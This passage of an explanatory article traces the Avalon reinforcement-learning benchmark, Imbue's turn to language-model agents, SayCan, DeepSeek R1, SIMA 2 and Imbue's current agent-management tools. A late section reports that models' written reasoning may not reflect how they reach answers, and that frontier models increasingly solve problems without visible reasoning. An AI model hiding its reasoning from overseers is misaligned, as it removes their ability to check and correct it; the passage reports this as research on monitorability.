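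Few other researchers seem to have used Avalon. The only outside group known to have published scores is at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria. In the group's paper, *Semantic HELM*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) tried to give agents a memory that people can read. Their system uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to turn what the agent sees into words. A pretrained language model then condenses this history into a summary for the agent. The language model serves only as a memory and does not choose actions.

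The Semantic HELM paper trained agents on Avalon's 16 basic tasks with Generally Intelligent's curriculum, but for only 10 million steps. Semantic HELM scored 0.155, compared with 0.146 for PPO without a memory and 0.168 for DreamerV2. The differences from PPO were not statistically significant. When trained for 50 million steps, PPO did about as well as methods with a memory, so the paper concluded that Avalon does not require one.

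That conclusion probably holds only for weak agents. In find and gather, where food may be out of sight, remembering where it has already searched should help an agent. But an agent that can't get past the obstacles will fail whatever it remembers.

In the Linz results, PPO scored 0.146 after 10 million steps, close to the 0.165 that Albrecht and colleagues reported after 50 million. This suggests that the company's scores are reproducible and that most of the learning happens early.

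Other researchers cited Avalon in papers on their own environments, including *RL-ViGen* (2023), a benchmark for how well agents cope with visual changes, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which describes a virtual laboratory for comparing AI systems with animals. Procgen is three years older than Avalon, but researchers were still training new agents on it in 2025.

The code, trained networks, test worlds and human recordings are all public, and Albrecht and colleagues provided tutorials for training agents and building new environments, so access was not the obstacle to wider use. The computing power needed may have been one. The company advertised that a single GPU was enough to train state-of-the-art agents, but Paischer and colleagues cut their training to a fifth of the standard length and left out two of their comparison methods, partly because of limited computing power. The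 near-zero compositional scores may also have put people off, since a benchmark on which every method fails is not much use for comparing them.

The company also soon turned to other work. In February 2025 the repository's installation instructions were still for version 1.0.0. Albrecht and colleagues had extended Avalon internally to handle several agents at once, along with simple sound and language inputs, but published no scores from that work. Their project page now says significant new features are unlikely because the company is concentrating on agents that work in text-based environments.

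No published overall score on Avalon appears to have passed the 0.228 that IMPALA reached in 2022, so the benchmark gives little idea of how well current systems would do. Results from another 3D game suggest that agents have improved a great deal. *GTAGym* (2026) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 150 tasks in Grand Theft Auto V that involve navigating, interacting with objects and using guns. The best model configuration succeeded 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 89.8 percent for people. These models had learned from huge amounts of existing data before they saw the tasks, while Avalon's agents learned from scratch. *GTAGym* also allows at most 300 rounds of interaction per task, whereas an Avalon agent may have to control its head and both hands for up to 9,000 steps.

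## Why the company turned to agents that reason in language

Generally Intelligent was already studying language models when it released Avalon. In October 2022 it was exploring tasks in which agents would follow language instructions. That December, three of its researchers presented a workshop paper on GPT-3's ethical judgements at NeurIPS, where the company also presented Avalon.

In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) had GPT-3 label actions in short scenarios as wrong or not wrong. They raised its accuracy to 94.5 percent by starting each prompt with labelled examples that shared words with the scenario. Paid human workers scored 93.7 percent. The 0.8-point gap is not much larger than the 0.6-point margin of error on the human score.

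They wanted to show how misleading such a score can be. GPT-3 correctly labelled a scenario in which the speaker ignores friends' warnings and drives home drunk, but mislabelled it when the speaker added that they drove slowly and carefully. More than half of its errors were on scenarios that no human had got wrong. On some scenarios, larger versions of the model were more confident in the wrong answer.

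Imbue's *The state of LLM ethical decision-making* explained that the company was interested in language models because general-purpose agents need to reason, and these models might give them that ability. Imbue had tested a possible component for its agents and found it unreliable. It later reported that GPT-4 did much better, but could not tell whether the model reasoned better or had benefited from fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

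By March 2023 the company had shifted its focus to agents for browsers, desktops and documents, according to its notes for a podcast episode that month (Generally Intelligent, 2023). It still used RL, alongside large language models and self-supervised learning.

In September 2023 Generally Intelligent announced its new name, Imbue, and a $200 million funding round that valued it at more than $1 billion. Investors included the Astera Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Imbue was training its own language models for reasoning, each with more than 100 billion parameters, and had a cluster of about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 processors. It used these models to build experimental agents, mainly for writing code, which its staff used in their own work.

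Imbue started with code partly because it is one of the few kinds of text online that spell out reasoning, and partly because agents can use it to act on a computer. Another reason was that a program either passes its tests or fails them. Someone still has to write the tests, but they give a clear measure of success across many tasks, which is much of what the founders had wanted from Avalon's reward.

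Imbue wrote that its goal remained the same, but in 2023 it described that goal as "practical AI agents" that could accomplish larger goals for people, whereas in 2022 it had described agents with "human-like intelligence".

In an undated note on Avalon's project page, Albrecht and colleagues wrote that their results had pushed them towards agents that reason more explicitly. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and investors' quickly growing interest in language models probably mattered too.

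### Qiu's reasons

Qiu explained the change to Latent Space in October 2023. The company had given up on pure RL, which here means training an agent from scratch on reward alone, with no pretrained language model. Qiu gave four reasons:

- Agents trained this way did not learn to plan or reason. They learned physical skills such as climbing hand over hand, but "couldn't do any higher level things".
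- They could not perform even the physical skills consistently.
- Users need to see why an agent is doing something and to correct it along the way.
- SayCan, a robotics project from 2022, had shown that a robot could plan in natural language.

The need for control seems to have mattered most. When the hosts asked whether language mattered more for the agent or for the people inspecting it, Qiu said it mattered much more for the people. Qiu also thought that fairly general "end-to-end" agents, which go straight from observations to actions, would probably be possible eventually, but that people should not want them. The turn to language was partly a judgement about what makes a good product, so a later success for pure RL would not prove it wrong.

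### How SayCan plans

A language model on its own may suggest things that a particular robot can't do. If someone has spilled a drink, it might recommend a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, solved this by giving the model a fixed list of skills to choose from, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". SayCan gives each skill a score:

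score = p(skill is the right next step | instruction, steps so far) × p(skill succeeds | current situation).

The first probability comes from the language model, which rates how well each skill's description continues the text of the plan. The second comes from a value function, a network that uses the robot's camera image to estimate whether the skill would work. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, SayCan adds that skill to the plan, and the process repeats until the model chooses "done".

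Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view. The value function might then give picking one up a 0.05 chance of success and finding one a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84 percent of them and carried out 74 percent successfully. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the value functions, the share of suitable plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 percent. A network that received the full instruction directly, without the language model, completed none of the tasks.

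A better language model also improved the robot's performance. SayCan planned 84 percent of the tasks correctly with PaLM, the model used in the main tests, and 70 percent with FLAN, a smaller model. This was a strong argument for the company's turn, because an agent that plans in language can improve whenever language models do, while an agent trained from scratch gains nothing from them.

SayCan still depended on RL, however, for its value functions. These were trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equaled the chance of success. The skills themselves were learned mostly by imitating people, which worked better than RL at the time. SayCan could plan with these skills but couldn't make up for weak ones. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer, it planned all 21 test requests correctly but carried out only a third of them.

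### Whether Avalon showed that pure RL can't plan

Even the best Avalon agents failed in most of the worlds that test a single skill, which is a more basic problem than planning. A language model could have given such an agent a plan to climb a cliff and then jump a chasm, but the agent would still have failed to climb most cliffs. The published scores therefore support Qiu's complaint about unreliable skills much better than the claim about planning. The company could have distinguished the two problems by adding a SayCan-style planner to its Avalon agents and testing them on the navigate task, but it published no such experiment.

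Qiu also gave Latent Space a generous account of the agents' physical skills, saying that agents had learned to open "very complicated" doors with several switches and a lever, though not consistently. In the results that Albrecht and colleagues published, the best average score on the open task was only 0.126, and the easiest doors in that task need no opening. Agents may have opened a difficult door now and then, or done better in later experiments that the company did not publish.

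The agents that replaced them weren't consistent either. When Latent Space asked which of Imbue's internal agents were the most and least successful, Qiu answered, "The agents don't work." The exceptions did very small jobs, such as changing the colour of a button on a website. Both approaches were unreliable in 2023, so reliability was a reason to prefer language agents only if they were likely to improve faster. They did improve faster, and agents that write code now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

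The published training runs were too few and too short to judge pure RL in general, and pure RL has produced planning elsewhere. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. But it could use the exact rules of Go to search through future moves, and an agent in an unfamiliar 3D world has no such rules to use.

Qiu's broader judgement has independent support. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that embodied agents trained from scratch largely failed to generalize beyond their training settings. That finding is a good reason for a small company to stop investing in the method, but it doesn't show that more training or better algorithms would fail.

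### RL with a better starting point

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much RL could improve a pretrained language model's reasoning. Its experimental model R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from a huge amount of text. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains in an updated section, DeepSeek then used simple rules to reward the model for giving a correct final answer or working code, and for following the required format. The model's reasoning improved greatly, though DeepSeek gave it no human-written examples of reasoning in this training.

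The survey calls this "pure" RL because DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training on worked examples. It was not pure in Qiu's sense, since the model already had a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. That knowledge helps with sparse reward because a pretrained language model can solve some mathematics problems before RL begins. RL can then make those successful attempts more likely. Like Avalon's difficulty curriculum, pretraining makes early successes common enough to learn from.

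R1-Zero also raises the question of whether Imbue needed to teach its models particular reasoning strategies, as it planned to in 2023. Qiu said that Imbue generated data to teach strategies such as noticing confusion and checking the evidence for a claim, instead of hoping that the models would work them out for themselves. DeepSeek found that RL could bring out a lot of reasoning without such data, though the base model's training text probably included many examples of reasoning.

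The final model, R1, still needed examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of conversational examples before applying RL, and rewarded it for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then alternated between training on more examples and RL. The Avalon and R1 results together suggest that the main weakness of Avalon's agents was that they were trained from scratch, and that RL was still worth using.

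### Embodied agents built on language models

DeepMind has since combined 3D worlds, RL and a pretrained model in its SIMA 2 agent. SIMA 2 plays commercial video games, such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, by watching the screen and using a simulated keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that can also process images. The SIMA Team first trained it on recordings of people playing, labeled with instructions that matched the players' actions. They added a smaller set of examples in which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue to match the actions. Finally, the team used RL to train the agent on tasks whose success a program could check.

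SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the games it had trained on, and came close to the human average. People often ran out of time in these tests, since some tasks lasted as little as three seconds. SIMA 2 still lagged in combat and gathering resources, but the SIMA Team reported that it generalized well to games it had not trained on.

Language gave SIMA 2 abilities that its predecessor lacked. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. It could also follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. But SIMA 2 also learned from many human demonstrations, which Avalon's baselines did not use, so its success doesn't show how much of the improvement came from language.

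The general-purpose models that *GTAGym* tested in 2026 had also learned from existing data before they tried to play. Today's embodied agents usually learn from language and images before they learn to act, which reverses the order the founders proposed.

This evidence supports Imbue's decision to stop training agents from scratch, as most of the field has, but not its move from 3D worlds to code editors and browsers. Text-based environments suited Imbue because its staff could use coding agents every day, though embodied research remained viable. The SIMA Team still regards virtual worlds as a training ground for agents that may eventually control robots. Investors have backed similar work, including about $134 million in 2025 for General Intuition, a start-up that trains agents on recordings of video-game play.

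### Whether users can see why an agent acts

SayCan is easy to inspect because its plan determines what the robot does. A user can read the next step, see how the language model and the value function scored the alternatives, and stop the robot before it acts. Researchers could replay an Avalon agent's episode and work out from its movements that it was lifting a latch by jumping, but a user could not ask the agent why.

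The reasoning a language model writes before an answer gives less certainty about how it reached that answer, because the answer may not depend on the reasoning. Imbue's founders had evidence of this before the company turned to agents that reason in language. In their 2022 ethics paper, Albrecht and colleagues gave GPT-3 the wrong answer to a scenario and asked it to explain that answer. It produced alarming justifications for unethical acts. A model that can justify a wrong answer it was given may also explain its own answers in ways that have little to do with how it reached them.

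Qiu had a better test in mind than reading the text. Imbue was building tools that let a user change a step in an agent's reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, that step probably mattered. This works only when the model writes down its important steps. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Language is still a convenient way to direct an agent and check its plans, but it has become a less dependable guide to how the agent reached them.

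### What Imbue builds now

In 2023, Imbue did not intend to turn its coding agents into a product. But its first product, released in October 2025, was Sculptor, a workspace where programmers run several coding agents at once. At the start of 2026, Imbue's leaders decided that the company had fallen into the habits of an ordinary start-up, and they moved it to small teams that release many open software projects.

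Several of these projects help people manage coding agents. AI Engineer's *Imbue* lists Blueprint, which helps plan coding work; Latchkey, which manages agents' login credentials; and Vet, which catches agents' mistakes. According to Product Hunt's *Imbue*, mngr runs hundreds of Claude agents in parallel. The company also offers Bouncer, which filters a user's feed on the social network X. With these tools, Imbue emphasizes its own language models much less than it did in its 2023 plans.

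Its research tool Catalyst, released in July 2026, is closer to the company's early work, when Qiu hoped to study exploration in Avalon. *Automating AI model research with evolution* (2026) describes how Imbue used Catalyst to improve the training of a small language model, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 proposing changes and testing them in five-minute runs. When the agent followed a single line of research, it decided that it had run out of ideas and kept repeating the same setup with different random seeds, so reasoning in language had not removed the need for exploration. Catalyst avoids this by maintaining several competing interpretations of the results. It favours those that lead to better solutions and more novel research plans, much as some RL methods reward agents for exploring. Imbue reported about three times the improvement of an ordinary research agent.

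Imbue has kept some of its 2022 aims. It still releases much of its software openly. It also continues its early interest in theory by using Catalyst to look for explanations of how neural networks behave (Imbue, 2026). In 2022 it planned to work on AI governance, and it now does policy work meant to protect individual liberty from the companies that control AI.

The company's leaders wrote in 2026 that they had started Imbue to increase human agency, meaning people's ability to direct their own lives. In its 2022 launch post, the company also hoped that AI would empower people, but its stated goal was to build generally capable agents with human-like intelligence. Imbue's current tools are mostly for people who direct agents built on other companies' models.
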